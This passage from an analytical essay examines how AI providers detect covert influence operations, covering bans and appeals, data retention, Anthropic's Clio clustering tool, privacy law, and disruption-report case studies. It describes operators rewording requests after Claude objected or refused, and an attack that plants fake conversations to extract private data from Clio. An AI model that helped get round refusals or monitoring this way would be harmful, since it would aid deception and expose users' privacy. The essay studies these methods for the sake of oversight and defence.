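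Public accusations need outside confirmation because the accused can't inspect the prompts. A provider can limit the damage from a mistake by publishing only what it has established, as Anthropic did when it named the French agency behind the 70 news sites without naming any clients. It could also publish a list of fake websites but leave out their suspected owner, which would warn readers and other platforms while investigators looked for better evidence.

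### Notice and appeal

A user who loses an account needs to know why. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company "may notify" users of the details and reasons for a decision, but it does not promise to. Users can appeal by email or through its support service, and OpenAI reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* sets a target of 10 business days for reviewing appeals and complaints, though complex cases may take longer. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI said a person reviews appeals against account terminations. It also said people usually made the individual findings that could lead to a termination, while an automated system counted them and sent warnings.

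Users banned by Anthropic have to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says they can still delete their account and usually export their data, although some violations restrict what they can export. People whose organisation is on hold can request a separate review. On that page, Anthropic doesn't promise an explanation or a deadline, and it warns that replies are currently slower than normal.

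A notice could identify the rule and the conversations in question without explaining how the provider found them. The fishing association's press officer would then know to send proof that the members exist, while someone told only of a "violation" might not guess what to send. Providers have some reason to withhold their detection methods. If Ana learned from the notice that a spelling mistake in her template had linked her to Tomas, both would correct it next time.

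An appeal might not help the dissident, because Anthropic could still ban her for using Claude from Tehran. Appealing might also require her to reveal the identity she is trying to protect.

Even a technical fault can leave users arguing with an appeals team. OpenAI's status page acknowledged that an issue had caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". Pulsetic's *Incident #4326* (2026) dates this to 5 June and records a recovery in under three hours. In what may be the same case, a user complained in the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated* (rvarella) that the company was denying appeals without explanation. OpenAI's support team replied that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts, and asked anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. OpenAI could recognise this mistake because it affected many accounts at once, a signal that would be missing if it wrongly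 banned a single press officer.

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals, but they cover every kind of violation. The figures come from Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* for the second half of 2025 and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* for the first half of 2026:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
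| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Success rate | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals more than tripled, perhaps because Anthropic banned more people by mistake or because it became better at correcting its mistakes. The 42,000 successful appeals in 2026 were only 0.4% of that period's bans, which would be a low error rate if every wrongly banned user had appealed. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would be about 1.2 million mistaken bans. Both assumptions are probably wrong. Some innocent users probably gave up without appealing, and many of the banned accounts may belong to spammers who opened another account instead.

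OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports, but no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings as suspensions in its EU data, so the suspension count includes users who never lost access.

Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. In the EU, users can already challenge some decisions through OpenAI's complaints procedure and out-of-court settlement. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Requirements for independent audits, risk assessments and data access for researchers will apply from January 2027 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).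 The designation is for ChatGPT's search function, and it is not yet clear how far the duties extend to ordinary chats. If they cover those chats, an auditor could examine a random sample of accounts banned for covert influence, including those whose owners never appealed, and estimate how many bans were wrong.

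## Limiting how much private conversation is read

To judge whether those bans were fair, an auditor would have to read the users' conversations, as the provider's staff had already done. An innocent user would then have another stranger reading their private work. The author of a Facebook comment chose to publish it, but the prompts behind it may include an angrier draft the author discarded, a client's confidential file or the name of a journalist's source.

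Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed health topics with a chatbot anyway.

Wrongly flagging an account can therefore do harm even if the provider never acts on the flag. In the example of 10 million accounts, nearly all the users who asked a model to hide their nationality were innocent. Reviewers who opened every such account would read the private conversations of about 100,000 innocent people. Many of them would be émigrés, dissidents or reporters with foreign sources, who have more to lose than typical users if the wrong person reads what they wrote.

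### What the providers keep

An investigator can read only what the company has kept, which varies by product. Anthropic sets out its retention rules in *How long do you store my data?*, *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. OpenAI's developer documentation gives the rules for its API, which lets companies' own software call a model. OpenAI explained its rules for ChatGPT in a response to The New York Times, which is suing it over copyright.

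| Service | What the provider keeps | Who may read it | Date of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal plans | Chats until the user deletes them, then for up to 30 days. Flagged chats for up to 2 years | A small number of authorised staff | Privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026 |
| Claude's most capable models, business customers | Prompts and outputs for at least 30 days | A few approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag | 9 June 2026 |
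| The same models with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Nothing, if the customer stores the data in its own cloud | The customer's staff | Announced 1 September 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Deleted chats for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it | Trained staff, after an automated flag | 2025 (retention), 28 April 2026 (review) |
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Trained staff, after an automated flag | Late November 2026 |
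| OpenAI's API, zero data retention | No prompts or outputs, except images that may show child abuse | Nobody at OpenAI, except for those images | Late November 2026 |

The date in the first row comes from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic also keeps its safety software's scores of a flagged chat for up to seven years. If the software wrongly flagged a dissident's letter, Anthropic could keep the score five years longer than the letter itself.

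Even with zero data retention, OpenAI's software checks each request as it arrives. On 19 August 2026, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, OpenAI previewed an addition called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across several requests. The customer controls the stored text or the key that decrypts it, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026) distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't.

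These arrangements suit a bank better than the search for influence operations. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends its alerts to the customer, which makes sense if a thief has stolen an employee's login. But if the customer is the marketing agency, the alert about Ana goes to her boss. Under OpenAI's scheme, the provider receives the alert but not the text. OpenAI would have to decide whether to ban the agency based only on a label, and it could learn about an innocent explanation only if the agency chose to share it.

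OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read whatever its software flags. But OpenAI has to tell the customer in writing beforehand, and an influence operator would presumably realize it was under suspicion and change its behavior.

Anthropic requires data retention for its most capable models because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these models, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both added on 9 November 2026. Anthropic is letting eligible businesses use the Fable models with zero retention until the new safeguards are ready. The retention requirement would have made little difference to the influence operations in its September report, because Anthropic found that all of them used older or smaller models.

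Large businesses negotiated much of this protection. Anthropic developed its safeguards with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's scheme does not cover personal ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention. The dissident probably has a personal account, and so gets less privacy than a bank.

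People other than investigators also read conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, describes a project in which OpenAI pays contractors to rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes hints at where the person lives. OpenAI first uses software to remove personal details, but acknowledges that the software can miss some. Anthropic uses human review for users who opt in, and Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. A strict limit on investigators won't protect a dissident much if a contractor can read the same conversation.

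### Looking at groups before people

A provider can learn a lot about how people use a model without any employee reading a conversation. The best-documented tool for this is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Clio*. It works in stages:

1. A small model reads each conversation and notes a few "facets", such as the language and what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. For Ana's request, it might note "write comments opposing a local energy project".
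2. Software groups conversations whose notes have similar meanings.
3. It discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the notes from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio sorts the groups into broader categories and displays them on a map that staff can explore.

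Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages. It assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On invented conversations about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. People who checked its summaries of 200 real conversations found 96% of them accurate. Most of the mistakes were summaries of long conversations that left out some of the subjects discussed. In a privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private data.

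The accuracy figures show that Clio usually identifies the topic of a conversation, but not that it can identify covert intent. The summary "Write comments opposing a local energy project" would describe both the fishing association's request and the agency's. Clio can also group conversations by other facets, so a provider could have it extract what each user wants to hide from the audience and group the answers. The provider would need to test that facet separately, because a model summarising a conversation with forty comments could easily omit the instruction that nobody should connect them to the agency.

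Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated misuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In one case, many accounts were asking for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. Simpler tools that look for matching text would have missed some of the networks Clio found, because the operators varied the format of their requests.

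Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about US politics, and staff followed up on suspicious groups of them. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material. The company's blanket rules banned this at the time, so some users probably lost access for work that Anthropic would now allow. Grouping conversations reduces how many people read them, but it doesn't prevent users from losing access under rules that are too broad.

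Staff can also use Clio to correct other detectors. Anthropic grouped the conversations its classifiers had flagged and found some groups that seemed harmless, containing job applications, programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. If a detector of hidden sponsors kept flagging charities' press releases, staff could notice the pattern in Clio's summaries and fix the detector without opening most of the releases.

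Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and given outsiders some access to its results. In a spring 2026 pilot, it let three research groups design studies of how people use Claude. The groups were laboratories at Stanford and Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR (Anthropic, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, 2026). Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit, in which outside testers could not identify any users.

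Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, doubt that this audit was tough enough. They ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset. They then added fake conversations designed to make Clio group them with a target's conversation and reveal its contents. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the answers they were confident in were almost always right. The attack worked on fewer conversations when the dataset was larger.

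Anthropic acknowledged the risk, raised questions about how practical the attack would be, and described countermeasures it was exploring. Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on medical conversations but argue that someone could adapt it to other sensitive subjects. An adapted attack might reveal a dissident's political opinions.

Some researchers favour systems with formal privacy guarantees, such as Urania, which places a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published results. That limit would be valuable for research on ordinary use, but it is a drawback for investigators because a small influence operation consists of a few people, whose data should also hardly affect the results.

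Clio's minimum group size has the same drawback. Ana and Tomas have two accounts between them, and the largest influence operation for which Anthropic gave a number had 29. Clio might discard a group containing only their requests as too small. If it grouped their requests with other people's comments about energy, the analyst might see only an unremarkable summary of a popular subject.

### From a group to a named account

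For enforcement, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check. The results can be linked back to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff can see them. The privacy audit of 5,000 conversations tested the protected version, so it is weak evidence that the version investigators use protects privacy.

A provider has to read the actual conversations before it bans an account, because the account holder deserves a decision based on what they wrote. If 4% of summaries are inaccurate, a chart of popular topics is still useful, but a provider that banned people based on summaries would punish some of them for a model's mistake. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio cannot definitively determine what a user intends. Anthropic does not take automated action based on Clio's groups alone, and designated reviewers read the conversations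 in suspicious groups.

Those reviewers could start with Ana's requests about the cable and open the rest of her account only if they needed to. Her questions about a rash might then go unread. But the innocent explanation, such as the rest of a novel, may be in the part they haven't read. Before a ban, a reviewer should look for material that could clear the user, even if that means reading more. Software could search the account for signs of a manuscript, a class or a real organisation's members, and show the reviewer those passages first.

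### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bans the processing of personal data that reveal political opinions unless a listed exception applies. A company's legitimate interest in preventing abuse can justify processing ordinary personal data, but it is not one of the listed exceptions. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public". It may apply to a researcher who reads someone's public posts, but not to an AI provider that reads drafts of those posts in private conversations.

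A provider could ask users for explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and users may have little choice if they can't use the model without agreeing. It could also rely on a law that permits such processing for reasons of substantial public interest, if the country has a suitable one. Automated analysis counts as processing too, so the same rules apply even if no human reads the text. A detector that looked only for hidden sponsors would be easier to defend than one that recorded opinions, but it would still have to process political content to distinguish praise for a minister from praise for a product.

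Providers must also tell users what happens to their data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data. As Constantin explains, the duty applies whether or not the person who later receives the data can tell whose it is. Removing usernames therefore wouldn't excuse a provider from telling users that other people may receive their chats.

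In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 does not generally stop a company from reading messages stored on its own service, but it restricts disclosure of their contents. The government usually needs a warrant to demand those contents, while a subpoena may be enough for a name or payment details. A company may choose to disclose the contents in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

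Congress wrote the Act with email and remote data storage in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers conversations with an AI model. One of its protections does not apply if the provider may access the contents for purposes beyond storage and processing. Terms that let a company read chats for its own purposes might therefore weaken the user's protection against disclosure to others. If the Act applies, a provider would also need a legal basis for quoting prompts in a public report, such as the user's consent or a need to protect its own rights.

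Users can't count on deletion either. In the New York Times case, a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve conversations it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never kept their data. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The users were not suspected of anything, and their conversations were relevant only because they might show how ChatGPT used news articles.

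### When a government asks

According to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, the company received 75 requests for the contents of users' data in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received 224 requests for other information, such as account details, and complied with 146. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI reports 146 requests for contents and 620 for other information. These numbers are small for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but requests for contents nearly doubled between the two periods.

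Companies also contact the authorities on their own initiative. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison. Anthropic shared information from its September cases with authorities "where appropriate", wording that leaves the company to decide which governments should know about an operation.

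Governments usually name a person and ask for that person's data. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes "reverse searches", in which a government names a prompt and asks who wrote it. In one American child safety case, a suspect had told an undercover officer about some of their ChatGPT prompts, and the government used those prompts to identify the suspect. Abdalla considers that request appropriately narrow but warns that governments could misuse the technique.

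A government could, for example, ask an AI company to identify everyone who had requested posts against its energy minister. Prosecutors in the United States have already sought personal data about political critics. Whittaker (2026), in *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Reddit pushed back on four grand jury subpoenas concerning users who had criticised the country's immigration enforcement agency. Reddit argued that the users appeared to be exercising their right to free speech.

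A provider that labels users' political requests in order to detect influence operations would already have much of such a list. Abdalla notes that what a company can disclose depends on what data it retains and whether it can link that data to a user. The provider could reduce the danger by deleting the labels of users who turn out to be innocent, or by not storing labels with an account name until several signs of an operation have appeared.

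### What each safeguard costs

Some safeguards cost investigators very little, while others could prevent them from finding an operation at all.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it costs detection |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | The privacy of users whom a summary or a few messages can clear | Time, and cases where the telling phrase isn't in the summary |
| Audit logs that reviewers cannot alter | Users against curious or corrupt staff, if somebody checks the logs | Almost nothing |
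| Short retention | Everyone, against leaks, court orders and later changes in the rules | Evidence from slow campaigns |
| Storage under the customer's control | Confidential business files | Most of the evidence, if the customer is the operator |
| Independent review | Users whom the provider's staff misjudged | Time, and one more person reads the conversation |
| Transparency counts | Users as a group, by revealing a sudden rise in searches or disclosures | Little, if the categories are broad |

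For its most capable models, Anthropic already has staged access and logs that reviewers can't alter. Neither would stop an honest reviewer from viewing thousands of innocent accounts for a weak reason. A provider could publish how many accounts its staff viewed while looking for influence operations, and how many were innocent. Users would learn much more about their privacy from these figures than from the number of bans.

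Whether to delete prompts quickly is a harder choice. A 30-day window would cover the two weeks between the refused plan against Japan's prime minister and the status report. But the seven invented journalists of Bogus Bylines published for more than a year. With only the last month's prompts, OpenAI might have found a few polished articles and pitches without realising how long the operation had lasted. Keeping flagged accounts' prompts for longer solves part of this problem, but only if the software flags the account within the first month.

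Critics can object that these safeguards make the search more orderly without justifying it. Police normally need a reason to suspect someone before they read that person's letters, but a provider's software scans everyone's conversations to find suspects. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* draws a similar contrast with many cloud storage companies, whose customers expect them to look at files only when a warrant or other legal process requires it. It also criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for not disclosing their exact criteria for unsafe use and for not publishing independent audits of their new systems.

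Cost no longer limits searches like this. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so 10 million would cost about $5,000. People who know that software is examining their drafts for political deception may stop asking for help with political writing, and counts of bans or appeals would not include them.

The providers' best reply is that they can't find some kinds of misuse by examining one conversation at a time. For example, each conversation in the spam network that Clio found was within the rules. Operators' prompts also contain other people's private information. The activist whom an operator impersonated and the UN experts in the UAE-linked dossiers had an interest in someone finding the operators' accounts. If nobody had been able to read those accounts, protecting the operators' privacy would have harmed their targets' privacy.

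That reply justifies letting software compare accounts and letting people read those that show several signs with no shared innocent cause. It doesn't justify reading an account just because its owner wants to hide a Russian accent, or keeping a wrongly flagged user's scores for seven years. Anthropic's retention terms make no exception for flagged users whom a reviewer later clears. Deleting those users' scores would deprive investigators of evidence if one of them later turned out to be an operator. But the provider could flag the account again on new evidence, and a government could not demand the deleted scores.

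## What disruption reports prove and which operations escape

Letting a company's staff read private conversations is easier to defend if the reading catches covert operations. The public evidence that it does comes mainly from disruption reports, in which companies describe misuse they found and stopped. The first such report on influence operations, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), describes five operations that the company had stopped in the previous three months. Two came from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The operators mostly used AI to write posts and comments, and none of the operations rated higher than Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

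Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations by October 2026. If the first five are among them, OpenAI's rate of exposure fell from nearly two a month to fewer than one. Operators may have lost interest, but OpenAI may also have started with a backlog, later operators may have been more careful, or the company may have become choosier about which cases to write up. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't publish a count of the influence cases it closed without describing them.

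Anthropic described one influence operation in its first threat report, in March 2025, and nine in September 2026. Meta instead starts with networks of fake accounts on its own services. Google and Microsoft also publish research on state-backed operators. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detail about what operators typed into AI models.

### How Anthropic found nine operations

For each of its September cases, Anthropic explains how it found the activity:

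| Case | Who ran it | How Anthropic found it | Most revealing request | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-04001, Central African Republic | A Russian speaker linked to Politology | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Add pro-Russian and anti-French lines, and hide the signs of AI | Four |
| GTG-54002, about 70 news sites | A French advertising agency | Investigations "in the region" | Rewrite one story in opposite political directions | Two |
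| GTG-84005, Malaysia | An Istanbul technology company | Internal detections | Build software to run fake accounts | Two |
| GTG-24015, Russian state media | Four people supplying Russian state outlets | Internal detections | Possibly an order to present unverified claims as confirmed (Anthropic ties it only to "a Russian state media operation"); otherwise mostly routine news editing | None given |
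| GTG-34001, Iran | People working in or for three state propaganda bodies | Internal investigations | Make posts seem to come from foreign writers | Three |
| GTG-54006, Bangladesh | One operator in Gaibandha District | Internal investigations | Invent news stories in fixed batches | Three |
| GTG-84006, Iranian exiles | People linked to the Mojahedin | Internal investigations | Pose as a real activist | Two |
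| GTG-54004, Kenya | One unidentified operator | Tip from OpenAI | Make 50 tweets look spontaneous | One |
| GTG-84002, Sudan and the UN | One operator linked to UAE officials | Internal investigations | Keep the UAE out of witnesses' speeches | Three |

Anthropic credits its own work for seven of the nine operations and outside tips for two, but it mentions "internal detections" in only two of the seven. An internal investigation might begin with an automated flag, a newspaper article or an analyst's hunch, so the count doesn't show that software spotted all seven by reading prompts.

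The two tips show that a provider can hold revealing instructions without noticing them. Both led to accounts full of such instructions, including the Kenyan user's demand for tweets that looked spontaneous. Anthropic already had the instructions but says it began investigating only after an outsider contacted it. It has since built detections from both cases, which may catch the next operator who works in the same way.

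### A radio station in Bangui

The Russian speaker in the Central African Republic worked from the capital, Bangui, and used a single Claude account. Most of the work was for Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Wagner Group had set up. Each day the user gave Claude a topic and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts. The user coordinated this work with the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik Afrique and TASS, and with the Russian House, a cultural centre in Bangui.

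On an ordinary day, a reviewer of the account would have found local news in the style of a Central African journalist. The instruction to criticise France would have been weak evidence of an influence operation, because France is the former colonial power and many Central Africans criticise it of their own accord.

The user also had Claude help with the station's personnel work. Claude drafted job descriptions, a three-strikes dismissal procedure, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user scored employees' articles against a set of criteria and asked Claude whom to keep or fire. When Claude pointed out that the criteria were political, the user gave them neutral names and kept scoring.

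The operators also wanted the national broadcaster to carry their material. In return for airtime, they offered places on SputnikPro, a Russian state programme that trains foreign journalists. Listeners would then have heard Russian state material in the ordinary national schedule.

Foreign charities also train journalists in poor countries, pay for stations and help to write the contracts. But the Bangui user also kept files on opposition politicians. The user also forged documents from the Gendarmerie and the Ministry of Defence, starting from the original design files, which a media charity has no need to do.

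In the most dangerous request, the user asked for text naming real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude recognised the request as harmful and refused, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. Anthropic doesn't say whether the refusal alerted anyone at the company. If it didn't, reporting refusals to investigators would be an obvious improvement.

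This case has better outside support than most of the nine, because All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was involved. The prompts revealed the forgeries, the contracts and the daily routine, which outsiders would have struggled to discover.

### A counter-disinformation service with a thousand fake accounts

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company behind the Malaysian case, disguised its work better by presenting its platform as a service for defensive cyber-intelligence and countering disinformation. In internal documents, the operator called the platform a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

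Firms that really fight disinformation make similar requests. They collect posts from fake accounts, track which stories are spreading and sometimes simulate a campaign to test a detector. A provider that treated all such work as suspicious would keep flagging the people who expose influence operations.

The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to combine census and election data with millions of voter records. The resulting system profiled all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and looked for divisions over race, religion and royalty. This analysis is unpleasant, but a lawful party strategist might want much of it.

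The rest of the platform is harder to explain as innocent. It ran the thousand fake accounts on X. Claude rewrote real Malaysian journalism several times before the platform's news site, Malaysia Pulse, published it under invented bylines. The operator also produced dossiers of allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. Claude looked for evidence for the claims about named people and found none.

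Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that suggested a psychological operation. The operator then negotiated milder wording, much as the Bangui user had renamed the political criteria. In both cases, someone who read only the final request would have seen a less suspicious instruction than the user's first one. The account still contained the first version, so a reviewer should look at what a user asked for before the model objected.

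Anthropic does not name a customer. The operator asked for a million artificial views for the prime minister and attacked an opposition politician, which suggests a customer friendly to the government. But the operator might have picked the same targets for a sales demonstration to such a client, before anyone had paid. The operator also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. That bid is weak evidence either way, because a genuine counter-disinformation firm would want the same customer.

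### What the cases leave out

Disruption reports prove that some operators write revealing instructions, and that investigators can trace those instructions to real websites, broadcasts and fake accounts. The reports can't show how often this happens. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. That is a sensible way to warn other companies, but it means the cases can't be used to calculate rates.

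Even if a company publishes everything it finds, its reports can misrepresent influence operations as a whole, because some are easier to find than others. Suppose 100 operations use a model, 40 with revealing instructions and 60 with bland ones, and the company finds 30 of the first group and three of the second. Its report would describe 33 operations, 91% of them with revealing instructions, compared with 40% of all the operations. A reader might wrongly conclude that operators nearly always write revealing instructions.

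Neither company reports how many accounts its investigators reviewed in search of influence operations, how many users they wrongly banned, or how many operations they later learned they had missed. Without the first figure, readers can't tell whether seven internal finds is an excellent result or a poor one, because investigators may have reviewed 100 accounts or 100,000.

Outsiders can check some of the public traces, because Anthropic lists websites, social media handles and archived posts, and says that the full list of the French agency's sites is available separately. Anyone can confirm, for example, that Malaysia Pulse's domain was registered on 10 May 2026. But outsiders can't see the prompts, so they have to trust that the quoted ones are representative. In the Bangui case, Anthropic describes the political slant of "sampled activity" without saying how large the sample was or how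 it was chosen.

Readers also depend on investigators to admit when a link is weak, which investigators sometimes do. An account in the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign posted a cartoon showing the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, taking drugs. An account from an earlier Chinese operation had shared a video on the same theme. OpenAI considered the overlap insufficient to establish a connection, but thought it strengthened the impression of related activity on X.

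### Companies reporting on their own interests

OpenAI wants to build data centres in the United States, and in June 2026 it exposed a Chinese campaign against them. CyberScoop observes that the company "is not a neutral party" on this subject. In reporting the fake accounts, OpenAI also made an argument for building data centres. It wrote that the campaign mattered because Chinese operators were testing narratives against AI infrastructure, which it called "a foundation of US technological leadership".

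The finding may still be sound. OpenAI acknowledged that the campaign did not appear to have shifted public opinion, and CyberScoop notes that the company did not blame foreign propaganda for American opposition to data centres. OpenAI had also described other cases in the lowest two categories, so it was not unusual for it to publish one this small. Readers have more reason to question how much significance OpenAI gave the campaign than its evidence that the supposed Americans were fake.

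The same report covers accounts that accused OpenAI of leaking ChatGPT users' data, and OpenAI calls those allegations "entirely false". The company is best placed to know, but it also has the most to lose if they are true. Evidence that the accounts were fake doesn't prove the allegations false, because fake accounts can make true claims. An outside security audit would be much better evidence.

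Low impact figures are also convenient for a company whose product the operators used. OpenAI was in effect judging its own product when it announced "no significant audience increase due to our services" in the opening summary of its first report. Anthropic reports that none of the nine influence operations used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Its safeguards may be the reason, but an operator who wants short, simple posts doesn't need such a capable model.

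Companies also have reasons to make operations sound impressive. A foreign state makes a better headline than a lone marketer, and catching one makes the company look vigilant. Exaggeration can harm other people, because readers who come to believe that foreign trolls are behind every argument about electricity bills may stop listening to neighbours who are angry about theirs.

None of this shows that either company invented or distorted a case. Johnson reports that Latin American officials and fact-checkers had already responded to false claims that OpenAI later tied to Dark Clark. In March, for instance, Lupa Media examined a claim on TikTok that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. Such evidence is valuable because others produced it independently, before OpenAI published anything.

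### Operations with little to read

A user has to tell a model only what it needs for the job. If the marketing agency plans its campaign in a meeting room, Ana's account might contain only requests to shorten comments she has already written. The Kenyan operator worked partly like this, often drafting the tweets before turning to Claude. That operator still asked Claude to make the tweets look spontaneous, but one who was content with the drafts would not have needed to.

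Some deceptions don't require a suspicious instruction. The former editor of Sputnik Moldova used Claude for routine articles, which a chain of outlets then repeated. A better detector of concealment instructions wouldn't help with requests like those.

Operators can also divide their work among AI models from different companies, as the one in Bangladesh probably did with stories and pictures. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that threat actors may use different models at different stages. Each company may then see only a part of the operation that has a plausible innocent explanation.

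When an operator runs an open-weight model privately, as Storm-1516 may have done for its French articles, no AI provider can read the instructions. Evidence of such operations has to come from public text, behaviour on social media, payment records or leaks.

The operations that escape probably differ from those that are caught. Running a model privately takes some skill and equipment, so well-funded operators may be harder for providers to find than people like the person in Gaibandha with 29 accounts. But some operators with alternatives still use a provider's model for part of their work. The Chinese user who mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, for example, still brought status reports to ChatGPT. Disruption reports can't show how common this mixed use is compared with avoiding providers' models entirely, because operators who avoid them entirely never appear in the reports.

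### Why most campaigns reached so few people

Johnson writes that few of the campaigns OpenAI has tracked rated above Category Two. Dark Clark rated highest, at Category Five, followed by the Iranian articles at Category Four. Of the eight cases Anthropic rated, only the radio station rated above Category Three.

One explanation providers offer, and a flattering one, is that they stopped the campaigns early. The Malaysian case fits this explanation fairly well. The operator registered the news site in May 2026, its YouTube channel had published a single video, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions only up to August. With another year, the site might have found an audience.

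The French agency's network fits less well, although Anthropic says it disrupted that one early too. Many of the fake commenters had joined X by the end of July 2025. Since the report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, the network had at least four months to attract readers, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Sites that rely on search engines can take longer than four months to gain visitors, but the network looks more like a weak campaign than an interrupted one.

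"Stop News" had even more time. OpenAI first exposed this Russian operation in October 2024 and put it in Category Three, largely because of what it called apparent "information partnerships". The operators came back, but by August 2025 the main X account of their "Newstop Africa" brand had 172 followers, and its most popular post had four retweets (OpenAI, 2025). Their videos did better, with about 255,000 views on YouTube, but OpenAI found no sign that people had shared them or news outlets had cited them. An early ban can't explain this result, because the operators had already returned after one.

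In another Chinese operation, "Nine—emdash Line", OpenAI found that a post's only replies and reposts often came from the operators' own accounts, so an outsider who counted replies would have overestimated the audience. Follower counts can also mislead. One account in an operation called "Vague Focus" had 17,000 followers, but somebody had created it under a different name in 2014, posted for three days and then left it silent for nearly a decade. OpenAI thought this was typical of a hijacked account, in which case many of its followers had joined for other content.

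Weak campaigns therefore seem to explain much of the record, and early disruption some of it. The operators who did reach people mostly relied on existing audiences. NPR reports that campaigns that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts, and Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content. The Bangui user didn't have to build a following because the radio station already had one. The operation's Category Four rating doesn't measure what Claude added, since the station was broadcasting long before anyone used Claude to write for it.

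The ratings also have gaps. Anthropic gave no category to the four people who supplied Russian state media, although one of them wrote for a channel with a global audience. OpenAI rated only the public side of Vague Focus, at the low end of Category Two. It had too little evidence to judge the operation's social engineering (manipulating individuals directly), which could matter more than the public side because a private approach to one official could have more effect than 17,000 followers.

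Comparisons between cases are also unreliable, because a difference of one category may reflect the analyst's judgment as much as the campaign. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three because they appeared on several channels and platforms, though it found no sign of a wider audience. It put the Malaysian campaign in Category Two, though that campaign also used several platforms without reaching real communities.

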